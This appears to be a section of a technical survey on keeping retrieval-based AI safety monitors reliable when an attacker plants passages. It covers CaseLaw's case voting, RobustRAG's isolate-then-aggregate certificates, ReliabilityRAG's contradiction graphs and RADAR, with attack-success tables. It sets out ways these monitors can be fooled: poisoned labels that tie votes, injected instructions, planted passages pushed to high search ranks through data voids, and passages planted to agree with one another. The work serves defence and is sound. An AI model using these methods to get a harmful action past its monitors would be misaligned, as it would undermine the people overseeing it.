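*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer moderation system, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, that makes the final decision without a language model. A trained model first summarises each post in a fixed format. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 and counts a case's label as a vote only if the case's similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. The label with the most votes wins, and a post with no eligible votes goes to a person.

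The researchers compared CaseLaw with Class-RAG before and after a policy change that altered the correct labels of 20% of the posts. CaseLaw's average recall, the share of each class that it labelled correctly, fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while Class-RAG's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. The policy change was legitimate, but a relabelling attack has the same form. Since CaseLaw followed the operator's new labels so closely, it would presumably follow an attacker's too.

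In exchange, counting puts a known limit on the damage each record can do. That limit depends on the number of eligible votes, which may be far fewer than 16. Suppose only three cases pass their thresholds and all three are labelled "violation". Three planted "safe" cases that closely match the post can tie the vote. CaseLaw breaks ties by average similarity, so the close copies would win.

Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can overwhelm a vote, and recommend admitting cases that differ from one another. They were concerned with annotation errors, but the same rule would make it harder for an attacker to add copies. Expert moderators labelled the posts used in their tests. Apurba and colleagues instead consider libraries that automatically take in records from outside threat feeds. A single update to such a library could add more than two poisoned records, exceeding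 a guarantee that covers only two.

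## Reading each passage separately and taking a vote: RobustRAG

A nearest-neighbour vote has a guarantee because every record has a label and each label counts once. Retrieved passages have no labels, so a monitor must turn each passage into a vote to get the same guarantee. RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, does this by giving the model one passage at a time. The model may follow an injected instruction when it reads the passage containing it, but that instruction is not in its input when it reads the others. This design is called isolate-then-aggregate.

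### From ten passages to one answer

RobustRAG divides the k retrieved passages, in rank order, into groups of ω neighbouring passages. The default is ω = 1, so each passage forms its own group. The model receives the question with one group at a time and is told to answer from that text, or to say "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. The system drops the "I don't know" responses and combines the rest.

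When the question has a fixed list of possible answers, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. A monitor that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" can do the same. Open-ended questions are harder because three unpoisoned passages might produce "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest", and a simple count would treat these as three different answers. RobustRAG therefore either counts the keywords in the separate answers or adds up the model's next-word probabilities across passages.

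Counting votes by exact wording can even favour an attacker. *SMSR* (2026) shows this in AI agents that keep memories between sessions. When the system counted identical responses, the attacker won in 93% of 15 test scenarios, because the false responses repeated the same claim while the honest ones varied in wording. Counting the verdicts in the same responses instead cut the attacker's success rate to 13%, although the rate settled at 38% over 30 repetitions of the test. A monitor should therefore get a fixed label for each passage whenever it can.

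### Why some votes are safe against any text

In the injection setting described earlier, k' planted passages push out the k' lowest-ranked honest ones, and the other k − k' honest passages stay. The model reads each passage separately, so its answers from the remaining honest passages are the same as before the attack.

Let n_a be the number of votes for the leading answer a among the k − k' untouched passages, and n_b the number for any other answer b. The planted passages can't remove votes from a, and they can add at most k' votes to b. After the attack, the lead of a over b is therefore at least

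$$n_a-(n_b+k')=(n_a-n_b)-k'$$

This is positive whenever n_a − n_b is greater than k'. So if the winner leads every other answer by more than k' among the untouched passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. The proof makes no assumption about the content of the planted passages, so it covers false claims, injected instructions and attacks nobody has invented yet. It also holds if the attacker knows how the defence works.

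For example, a monitor might retrieve ten passages, of which an attacker can plant two. If the eight untouched passages vote 6 to 2 for "unsafe", two planted votes for "safe" make the count 6 to 4, and "unsafe" still wins. If the eight vote 5 to 3, the planted votes produce a tie and there is no certificate. If the attacker can plant five of the ten, no certificate is possible, because the planted votes can tie even a unanimous 5 to 0 vote among the untouched passages.

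If the attacker can rewrite honest passages instead, the certificate has to hold no matter which k' passages are lost. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was 71% against one injected passage and 59% against one rewritten passage.

The proof also requires the model to give the same answer every time it reads the same passage. The researchers ensured this for their open models by always taking the most likely next word. They couldn't do so for GPT-3.5, so they averaged its results over five runs. Strictly speaking, those results are estimates. Repeated clean runs by Li and colleagues showed that current judges don't always meet this requirement. A monitor built on such a model needs a lead large enough to withstand a few random changes as well as the planted votes.

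### Certificates for free text

In the keyword method, the model first answers the question from each passage. Software extracts the informative words and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A word counts once per answer, however often that answer repeats it. The words that reach a cutoff go back to the model in alphabetical order, and the model answers the question again using only this list. The cutoff is

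$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\beta)$$

where n is the number of answers left after dropping abstentions. For short answers, Xiang et al. set α = 0.2 and β = 3, so if there are ten answers, a word must appear in at least two of them.

Planted passages can raise the count of any word by at most k'. With a fixed cutoff μ, a word whose count in the honest answers already reaches μ always makes the list, and a word whose count is more than k' below μ never does. The attacker controls only the words in between, usually fewer than ten. The certification procedure tries every combination of these words, has the model answer from each resulting list, and certifies the question only if every answer is correct. This works only if k' is less than μ. Otherwise, the attacker could put any word on the list, and there would be infinitely many combinations to check.

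The next-word method combines the passages while the model is writing. At each step, the model predicts the next word separately from each passage and the answer so far, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities for each word. If the largest sum, A, exceeds the second largest, B, by more than a margin η, the system writes the word with the largest sum. Otherwise, it writes the word that the model would have chosen without any passages.

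Each planted passage adds between 0 and 1 to any word's sum, so k' of them can change the gap by at most k'. With A and B calculated from the untouched passages alone, the possible results are

$$\text{next word}=\begin{cases}\text{the leading word} & A-B>\eta+k'\\ \text{the leading word or the no-passage word} & |\eta-k'|<A-B\le\eta+k'\\ \text{the no-passage word} & 0<A-B\le\eta-k'\end{cases}$$

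Otherwise, the attacker might be able to choose the word, and certification fails. For short answers, Xiang et al. set η = 0, so the gap must exceed k' at every word. This condition is the vote certificate with fractional votes, and an ordinary vote is the special case where each passage puts all its probability on one answer.

For longer texts, a positive η lets some words come from the model's own knowledge of how a sentence continues. In the middle case above, the attacker can choose between two words, so the certification procedure has to follow both branches, and a biography can end up with more than a thousand possible versions. For some biography results, the researchers checked a random sample of 100 versions, so those results are also estimates, not proofs.

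### Certified accuracy on 7B models

Xiang and colleagues ran their main tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small models from 2023. They took 100 questions from each of three question sets and fetched ten passages per question with Google Search. With one of the ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71% for Mistral and 69% for Llama 2. On short-answer questions it ranged from 26% to 38%, depending on the model, the question set and the method of combining answers.

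The difference is encouraging for monitors because their verdicts resemble multiple-choice answers. Without an attack, Mistral answered 81% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so only about one correct answer in eight lacked a certificate. On the short-answer sets, roughly half of the correct answers lacked a certificate. With 100 questions per set, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points.

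Certified accuracy on multiple choice stayed above 50% with three of ten passages corrupted. It fell to zero at five, as the proof requires. Retrieving more passages helped with and without an attack, but the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages added less relevant information.

The researchers then measured two actual attacks, each using one planted passage. One passage contained an injected instruction, and the other contained fake evidence for a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama 2:

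| Questions | Method | Correct, no attack | Certified | Injection succeeded | False evidence succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 61% | none | 97% | 76% |
| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 64% | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| RealtimeQA | Next words | 61% | 31% | 5% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 57% | none | 93% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 56% | 31% | 10% | 9% |
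| Natural Questions | Next words | 53% | 36% | 6% | 5% |

Reading each passage separately made the injected instruction about as weak as ordinary false evidence, as one would expect if each passage controls only the answer drawn from it.

Accuracy under these attacks was much higher than certified accuracy. Mistral with keywords, for example, answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under either attack, but the researchers could certify only 38%. Its accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between those figures. The attacks were not designed to defeat RobustRAG. They repeated their message ten times within the planted passage, but RobustRAG counts each keyword at most once per passage.

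Later attacks did better against this kind of defence. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) describes a test that planted one document per question and retrieved the top five results. Against a RobustRAG-style defence, the attack succeeded on 43% of 100 targets from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS MARCO. These rates were lower than without the defence, but far higher than those in the table above. The researchers reused documents they had already tested on undefended systems, so an attack designed for the defence might do even better.

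These successes are consistent with the certificates, which cover a question only if the honest passages agree by a wide enough margin. With only five passages, that margin is harder to reach and the keyword cutoff is weaker. At Xiang and colleagues' settings, the cutoff for five answers is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so every word in a single planted answer would be included in the keyword list.

### Clean accuracy and running time

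Reading passages separately had little effect on accuracy in most of the clean question-answering tests. The largest drop was 7 points, for Mistral with next-word aggregation on RealtimeQA. The effect was larger for biographies, where an AI judge scored Mistral's output at 78 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and between 63 and 71 with RobustRAG. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, a later defence with some of the same authors, blame the information lost when a system reduces each passage to keywords or next-word probabilities.

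Reading passages separately can also make some newer small models more accurate, apart from any security benefit. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, gave five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions whose documents contradicted one another. Llama-3.1-8B answered 14% correctly when it read the documents together, and 51% when it read randomly chosen documents one at a time and took a vote. Qwen3-8B answered 61% correctly when it read the documents together, and 59% with a version of separate reading that also scored the documents. Lee and colleagues conclude that separate reading mainly helps models that get confused by several documents at once, and does little harm to the others.

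RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in tests with Mistral on a single A100 processor. Although it made ten separate readings, the slowdown was less than tenfold because each reading covered only one passage. The multiple-choice version, which is closest to a monitor, took 0.62 seconds per question instead of 0.38. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) criticises the design as computationally demanding for real-time use, since the number of model calls grows with the number of documents. For a monitor that reads ten short passages before an agent takes an action, an extra quarter of a second is probably acceptable. The extra calls would matter more for a monitor that screens every message on a large platform.

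### A check for a live monitor

The certification procedure behind these results can't run on a live monitor because it starts with passages known to be clean and requires the right answer for comparison. A certified accuracy of 70% therefore describes only a test set, and an operator can't use it to decide whether a particular verdict is safe.

A live monitor does have the votes in front of it, and these can be enough. Suppose that answer a leads every other answer by at least L votes, and that at most k' of the k passages are planted. To get back to the clean vote, we would swap the planted passages for the honest ones they pushed out. Each swap might take one vote away from a and give one to its rival, so it reduces the lead by at most two:

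$$\text{clean lead}\ \ge\ L-2k'$$

If the lead L is greater than 2k', the clean vote had the same winner. A 7 to 3 vote has a lead of four, so it passes this check for k' = 1. It fails for k' = 2 because two planted passages could have replaced two votes for the losing side, turning a 5 to 5 tie into 7 to 3.

The required lead is twice as large as in the test-time certificate because the monitor can't distinguish honest passages from planted ones. A planted passage might have both added a vote to the winner and removed one from the runner-up, changing the lead by two. Not every changed vote has this large an effect. As *Run-Off Election* (2023) explains, a vote that moves from the winner to a third answer reduces the lead over the runner-up by only one.

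Levine and Feizi (2020) had earlier used the same calculation for poisoned training data in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They split a training set into separate parts, trained a classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A poisoned training example could affect only one part, so they could certify the result against a number of changes equal to half the lead, rounded down. They broke ties in favour of a fixed label. A monitor that similarly resolves ties as "unsafe" could accept a 7 to 3 vote for "unsafe" even at k' = 2, but not a 7 to 3 vote for "safe".

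The check can fail even when the verdict is right, and an attacker can cause such a failure. If the clean vote is 7 to 3 and an attacker changes one of the seven, the result is 6 to 4. The verdict is still correct, but a lead of 2 isn't enough to pass at k' = 1. To be sure of passing after an attack, the clean lead must be greater than 4k', because the attack can remove 2k' and the check requires more than 2k' to remain.

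| Vote among ten passages | Lead | Largest k' at which an observed vote passes | Largest k' at which a clean vote is sure to pass after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 to 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 to 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 to 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who can't reverse a verdict may still be able to send it to a human reviewer, so an operator should measure how many clean verdicts fail the check before relying on it.

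Fetching k' extra passages makes the check less demanding. If the attacker has at most k' passages in the longer list, the honest passages there include all of the original top k. The monitor then has to allow only for planted votes, not for missing honest ones, so a lead greater than k' is enough. With k' = 2 and twelve passages, an 8 to 4 vote would pass. The quick check for nearest-neighbour libraries described earlier uses the same idea.

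All these checks depend on a value of k' that the operator has to choose. The operator can't infer it from the votes, since a 10 to 0 result might come from ten honest passages or ten planted ones. An operator might be able to justify k' = 1 for a collection where an employee must approve each document, but doing so would be much harder for the open web. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence works only when few corrupted passages get through, and suggest hardening the search step as well.

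### When few passages contain an answer

Abstentions keep irrelevant passages from adding random votes, but they also reduce the total number of votes. The winner's lead can't be larger than that total, so even a unanimous verdict needs at least 2k' + 1 votes to pass the live check, which is three for k' = 1 and five for k' = 2.

For example, if only three of ten retrieved passages bear on a message's safety and all three support "unsafe", the 3 to 0 vote passes for k' = 1 but not for k' = 2. A 10 to 0 vote would pass for k' = 4. The other seven passages produce no votes, so they add nothing to the guarantee even if they are unpoisoned.

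In the keyword method, abstentions also lower the cutoff. If only four honest passages yield an answer, one planted passage brings n to five, and the cutoff falls to one, as it does when the system retrieves only five passages. Xiang et al. let the cutoff fall so that the filter wouldn't remove every keyword when few passages have an answer. An operator more concerned with security could instead keep the cutoff above k' and accept more unanswered questions.

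The model also has to reliably follow the instruction to abstain. If it guesses when a clean passage is irrelevant, its guesses add random votes that reduce the lead. Llama 3.1 8B abstained reliably in Fasolino's test with irrelevant passages, but safety verdicts may be harder, because a model could reasonably answer "safe" instead of "I don't know" when a passage contains no warning. Seven irrelevant passages would then outvote three real warnings by four votes, and the wrong verdict would pass the live check at k' = 1.

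### Evidence split between two passages

Some pieces of evidence matter only when read together. For example, a monitor might have to decide whether somebody is misusing a company account. One retrieved passage is a ticket showing that the company retired the account on 3 March, and another is a log entry showing that the account downloaded customer records on 9 March. Companies retire accounts all the time, and this account used to download records every day, so a model reading the passages separately would label both "safe". Anyone who read them together would notice that somebody had used the account six days after its retirement.

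If the other eight passages are harmless, the vote is 10 to 0 for "safe". That verdict passes the live check for any k' up to four, but it is wrong even with no attacker involved. The check establishes only that a few planted passages didn't change the outcome. A test-time certificate would expose the problem because the procedure compares the verdict with the right answer, which a live monitor doesn't have.

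No other way of counting the ten verdicts would help. If the log entry had been dated 1 March, the download would have been legitimate, and the model, reading that passage alone, would still have labelled it "safe". The ten verdicts are therefore the same for both dates, although the correct overall verdict is different. The system discards the date when it reduces each passage to a label, before the vote.

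A multi-hop question requires facts from several passages. Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop questions and list multi-hop questions as future work. They offer two partial remedies, using larger groups of passages and splitting the question.

### Larger groups

A larger ω lets the model read several passages together. With ω = 3, ten passages form four groups, which removed Mistral's 7-point loss of clean accuracy with next-word aggregation. But certified accuracy fell as the groups grew, because one planted passage corrupts everything in its group. The planted passage also pushes the passages below it down one place, which changes the later groups, so certification has to consider every position where the attacker might insert a passage.

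In a vote, grouping passages reduces the number of planted passages a certificate can cover. Ten passages read separately can support a certificate against up to four planted ones, five groups of two against up to two, and the four groups at ω = 3 against only one. At ω = 3, two planted passages can corrupt two of the four groups. The remaining two groups can then lead by at most two votes, and the certificate requires a lead of more than two.

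Larger groups also don't reliably put the retirement ticket and the log entry together. If the ten passages were in random order, the two would be in the same group only 20% of the time at ω = 3. Even then, that group would vote "unsafe" and the other three would vote "safe", so the majority would still be wrong. The monitor could raise an alarm whenever any group voted "unsafe", but then a single planted passage could cause a false alarm.

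Reading every pair of passages would guarantee that the monitor read the ticket and the log entry together. Ten passages would take 45 readings, and each planted passage would appear in nine of them. To prevent one planted passage from forcing an alarm, the monitor would have to require at least ten "unsafe" pairs, but the ticket and the log entry make only one.

### Splitting the question

The other suggestion is to break a complex question into single-hop questions and apply RobustRAG to each. The monitor could ask when the company retired the account, take a vote, and then ask whether anyone had used the account after that date. This addresses the problem because the second question includes the first answer, so the model no longer has to find the connection within one passage.

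Splitting questions helps ordinary RAG systems. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) explains that some facts in a chain can be found only once an earlier one is known. On a set of three-hop questions, a single search retrieved the whole chain just 7% of the time. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) compared eight versions of a system on 5,000 multi-hop questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that splitting the questions improved accuracy but lengthened response times.

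But splitting introduces new errors. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of unresolved sub-questions and searches until it has dealt with each one. It missed less evidence, but it more often settled a sub-question too early or gave up without answering. Total errors therefore fell by much less than missed-evidence failures did.

None of these three studies measured certified accuracy, and a chain of sub-questions is harder to certify than a single question. Every step needs its own certificate, because a wrong retirement date would make the next search look for the wrong log entries. If 70% of steps had a certificate and the steps were independent, 49% of two-step chains and 34% of three-step chains would be fully certified. Each search also gives the attacker another chance to plant passages.

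Voting is also less reliable for specific facts, because they often appear in only one document. If a single ticket records the retirement date, the vote on that sub-question without poisoning is 1 to 0, and one planted ticket with a different date ties it. An operator would do better to look up such facts in a system of record that outsiders can't write to, as with the results of earlier checks.

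Somebody also has to know which sub-questions to ask. The wording of a typical multi-hop test question makes its parts fairly clear, but "Is anyone misusing this account?" contains no hint that the retirement date matters. An operator can write the sub-questions in advance for familiar kinds of misuse, but for unfamiliar ones the monitor may have to read the passages together before working out what to ask.

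## Keeping the largest set of passages that agree: ReliabilityRAG

RobustRAG bases its final answer on votes, keywords or word probabilities, so it loses whatever else the passages contained. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2025, uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust. The model then reads the trusted passages together, in full, and answers from them.

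### From separate answers to one consistent set

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG first gets a separate answer from each passage and drops the abstentions. It then compares every pair of answers using a second, smaller natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to classify two statements as agreeing, contradicting each other or neither. If the model puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.5, the system links the two passages.

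The result is a contradiction graph, with a point for each passage and a line between each contradictory pair. The system looks for the largest group of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Finding it can take exponential time, but 20 passages form only about a million groups. An ordinary processor can check them all in milliseconds.

If two groups are the same size, the system compares their highest-ranked passages, then their next highest, and chooses the group with the better-ranked passage at the first difference. A group of passages 1, 9 and 10 therefore beats a group of passages 2, 3 and 4.

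Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the best-selling smartphone in the US in 2023. The search returns five passages, the last two of which are planted. The answers generated from each passage separately are, in rank order, "iPhone 14", "iPhone 14", "iPhone", "fakePhone" and "fakePhone". An error-free contradiction test would find that each "fakePhone" contradicts all three honest answers, so the method would keep the three honest passages over the two planted ones.

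The paper's graph, however, has two largest groups: passages 1, 2 and 3, and passages 1, 2 and 5. The test must have caught the contradiction between passages 5 and 3 but missed the one between passage 5 and the top two. The rule breaks the tie in favor of passages 1, 2 and 3, so the model receives only honest text. If passages 3 and 5 had swapped ranks, the same rule would have let the planted passage in.

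For a monitor that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", the selection step is a majority vote with ties broken by rank. Every "safe" contradicts every "unsafe", so the largest consistent group is the set of passages with the more common label. The monitor can compare the labels directly, so it doesn't need an NLI model.

Unlike a vote, the method ends with the model reading the selected passages together, which could help when evidence is split between them. In the retired account example, the ticket and the log entry each look "safe" alone, so the method keeps both. The model could then detect that their dates conflict when it reads them together.

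But a planted passage that looks "safe" alone would also survive, and could then influence how the model reads everything else. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a passage might affect the model differently alone than alongside others. Their guarantees cover which passages the system selects and depend on assumptions about the content of the planted ones, whereas RobustRAG's certificate holds for any planted text.

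### Exact recovery below one half

If the contradiction test never errs and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the largest consistent group is the set of honest passages. The k − k' honest passages don't contradict one another, so they form a consistent group. A consistent group with a planted passage can't contain an honest one, because each planted answer contradicts every honest answer, so it has at most k' members, which is fewer than k − k'.

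This limit is one-half, the same as the median's, and it holds only if the honest passages all agree. Suppose three of ten passages are planted, and the seven honest ones split 5 to 2 because two are out of date. If the attacker supports the outdated answer, each answer has five passages and rank breaks the tie. Three planted passages can then change the answer, although the theorem covers four when the honest passages agree.

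### One fifth, if the test makes mistakes

The other theorem allows two kinds of error. Let ε₁ be the probability that the test wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. With m = k − k' honest passages and k' at most one fifth of k, the conditions are

$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

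where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability that the selected group contains any planted passage then shrinks exponentially as k grows, once k is large enough.

Raising μ lets the method tolerate more false contradictions but fewer missed ones. The table gives the limits when one fifth of the passages are planted, with δ close to zero, where the limits are most generous.

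| Passages retrieved | Honest (m) | μ | False contradictions must be below | Missed contradictions must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | close to ½ | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 8 | ¼ | 3.1% | 23.0% |
| 50 | 40 | close to ½ | 1.25% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 40 | ¼ | 0.6% | 26.7% |

The proof assumes that each false contradiction can remove one passage from the honest group. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of passages. Eight honest passages form 28 pairs, and forty form 780, so the limit on the rate of false contradictions tightens as passages are added.

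The theorem also needs many passages to give a useful guarantee. One term in its bound on the failure probability is exp(−μ(m − 1)/6). Even with μ close to ½, this term is 56% for eight honest passages, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a typical ten-passage system. With forty honest passages, the term is about 4%. Getting it below 1% takes about 57 honest passages, or 71 passages in total, and at that size the theorem requires the test to wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than 0.9% of honest pairs.

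The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% accurate on one with deliberately difficult examples. If we take the 9% error as ε₁ and the 30% error as ε₂, both exceed the limits in every row of the table.

Benchmark error only roughly approximates these rates, though. The benchmarks have three labels, and confusing "agreeing" with "neither" counts as an error there but doesn't add a line to the graph. That would make the true ε₁ lower than 9%. But honest sources sometimes disagree, and each such disagreement counts as a false contradiction in the theorem. The difficult examples also weren't written to get a false answer past this particular system. An operator would have to measure both rates on answers from the monitor's own passages.

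The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. If the test misses each contradiction with probability 20%, a planted answer goes undetected against all eight honest ones only about once in 400,000 attempts. But wording that makes the test miss one contradiction may well make it miss all eight, and the probability is then closer to 20%. The errors are correlated in that case, as they are when five judges read the same page.

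The method can work even when the theorem's conditions aren't met. Shen and colleagues simulated random graphs with 5% false contradictions and either 20% or 40% missed ones. The chance that a planted passage got into any largest group stayed near zero up to about 3 planted passages in 10, or 7 in 20. The 7-in-20 case is outside the theorem because more than a fifth of the passages are planted and the 5% rate of false contradictions is too high. The simulations still assumed that errors were independent.

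### One corrupted passage at the top or bottom

In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues retrieved ten passages and replaced either the first or the last with an injected instruction. These are the shares of 500 Natural Questions that each system answered correctly, using RobustRAG's keyword method:

| Model | Method | No attack | First passage corrupted | Last passage corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
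| Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary RAG | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RobustRAG | 51.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
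| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG's main gain over RobustRAG is in clean accuracy, which was 6 to 14 points higher. The gap was wider on biographies. With GPT-4o-mini, an AI judge gave ReliabilityRAG 80 out of 100, RobustRAG 61 and ordinary RAG 81. This supports letting the model read the original text at the end.

RobustRAG lost less accuracy than ReliabilityRAG when the first passage was corrupted, but its accuracy was lower to begin with. On TriviaQA, another question set, the two defences were about even when the top passage contained false evidence. ReliabilityRAG was two points ahead with Mistral, one point behind with Llama and level with GPT-4o-mini.

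A multiple-choice test is closer to a monitor's task. With Mistral and an instruction injected into the last passage, ReliabilityRAG got 68% right and RobustRAG got 50%. But this test again used RobustRAG's keyword method rather than its majority vote, so the result is weak evidence that a monitor should prefer ReliabilityRAG to a plain vote.

Much of ReliabilityRAG's protection doesn't seem to come from detecting contradictions. In one robustness check, Shen and colleagues reversed each result of the contradiction test with a set probability. At 50%, the graph is random and contains no information about the answers. Mistral still got 51% of RealtimeQA questions right with the last passage corrupted, compared with 60% for the intact system and 12% for ordinary RAG.

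This is likely because a random graph leaves only a few passages in the largest group, and a single planted passage is often not among them. Discarding passages at random would help much less against an attacker who had planted several.

The defence took 0.61 seconds per question with Mistral, compared with 0.17 seconds for ordinary RAG. Generating the separate answers took 0.27 seconds, and testing them for contradictions took 0.03 seconds.

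### 40% of the passages, 4% of the weight

For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues use random sampling to avoid searching an enormous number of groups. The system draws two passages at a time, giving each passage 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it, and the model answers from each pair. After 20 draws, the system builds a contradiction graph of the 20 answers and selects the largest consistent group as before.

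In one test with 50 passages, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy declined gradually as the number of corrupted passages rose to 20, while RobustRAG's fell much faster. The pattern was the same in a smaller test with ten passages. With four corrupted, ReliabilityRAG got about 52% of RealtimeQA questions right and RobustRAG about 26%.

The test conditions favoured the defence. Only 19% to 31% of the passages in the original search results contained the correct answer, depending on the question set. Shen and colleagues replaced the rest with reworded copies of passages that did, so that irrelevant text wouldn't confuse the comparison. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of an attack, but it means the unpoisoned passages nearly all agree, which will seldom be true of the passages a monitor reads.

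They also corrupted only the lowest-ranked passages. Under the sampling weights, the bottom 20 of 50 passages have 3.7% of the total weight, while the first passage alone has 10%. As a result, about 93% of the sampled pairs contain no corrupted passage.

To contaminate more than half of the sampled pairs on average, an attacker needs to poison the top four of the 50 passages (8%) or the bottom 39 (78%). These aren't the exact points at which the system's answer flips, because a contaminated pair doesn't always produce the attacker's answer. But they show that a single percentage is not very informative for a system that weights passages by rank.

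In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) later ran a test that fits this calculation. They put an injected instruction in three of 50 passages, with DeepSeek as the model. The attack succeeded against ReliabilityRAG 50% of the time when those passages were in the top three positions and 3% of the time when they were in the bottom three.

Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the sampling version. In their example, the attacker's passages have 10% of the weight, so 81% of the sampled pairs are clean on average. With 20 pairs, the probability that at least half are clean is about 98%. They assume here that the selection step can withstand corruption of up to half of the answers, which they prove only for an error-free contradiction test. Under the one-fifth limit, at least 80% of the pairs would have to be clean. Because the average is only 81%, the same calculation would require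 about 19,000 pairs to reach 98%.

### Are high ranks hard to capture?

Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it easier to reach position 40 than position 1, because search engine developers have worked for more than two decades to resist manipulated rankings. If they are right, favouring high ranks adds protection with little extra effort, but otherwise it gives the attacker more influence. In a test with 50 passages, a single planted passage made the final selection for 61% of questions when it was ranked first, compared with 0.8% when it was ranked last.

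An attack designed to evade the contradiction test raised the figure for first place to 72%. It didn't lower accuracy, because the planted answer had to hedge between the right and wrong options, and the model usually chose the right one.

The experiments measure the effect of a corrupted passage at each rank, but not how hard it is for an attacker to reach that rank, because the researchers placed the passage there themselves. They also reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, so the ranks in the tests no longer reflected Google's assessment of which sites to trust.

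Evidence from the live web suggests that the difficulty depends on the topic. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies attackers who try to get their content into AI answers. It builds on earlier work about "data voids", subjects with so little material that a new page has few competitors. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed. Monitors often look up subjects with few pages, such as a new scam or an unfamiliar piece of software.

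An attacker may not need to promote a new page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) considers pages that already appear repeatedly in search results and that any user can add to. Text planted there benefits from the page's existing rank. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why these policies are difficult to enforce at the source.

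In a private collection, rank usually measures only how well a passage matches the query. Planted passages can match very well, as they did in *PoisonedRAG*, so a monitor that searches its own collection shouldn't treat a high rank as a sign that a passage can be trusted. For private collections, Shen and colleagues suggest using other information, such as the author's seniority. Edit permissions for the document would probably be a better guide.

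*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives rank a smaller role. It builds a contradiction graph from individual sentences and scores each one mainly by how many sentences in other passages support it. If too many contradictions remain, or the surviving sentences come from too few websites, the model ignores the search results and answers from memory. With every passage corrupted, GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score was 40% with ordinary RAG, 76% without retrieval and 78% with MIRAGE. Nearly all of the benefit in this test therefore came from ignoring the passages, which a monitor can't do if it needs the documents.

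Relying on agreement instead of rank also has a weakness, because an attacker can plant passages that agree with each other. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) found that attack success against ReliabilityRAG rose from 23% when one of five passages was planted to 59% when three were.

### RADAR and search results that change

Search results change from day to day, and a correct answer can become outdated. RADAR, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to distinguish a real change from an attack by storing its previous answer.

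It also starts with separate answers and an NLI model, but it uses the strength of each agreement or contradiction instead of a yes-or-no link. Every passage i gets a score S_i for keeping it and a score F_i for discarding it. S_i is high if the passage ranks well and agrees with others that are themselves widely supported. F_i is high if it contradicts such passages. With y_i = 1 for a passage that the system keeps and 0 for one that it discards, RADAR minimises

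$$E(y)=\sum_i\big[y_iF_i+(1-y_i)S_i\big]+\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}\,|y_i-y_j|$$

where M_ij measures how strongly two answers agree. The last term is a penalty for separating passages that agree.

Suppose two passages agree, with M = 0.9 between them, and each has S = 0.7 and F = 0.1. A third passage agrees with neither and has S = 0.1 and F = 0.9. Keeping the first two and discarding the third gives a total penalty of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. Keeping all three gives 1.1. Discarding the third and one of the first two gives 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8.

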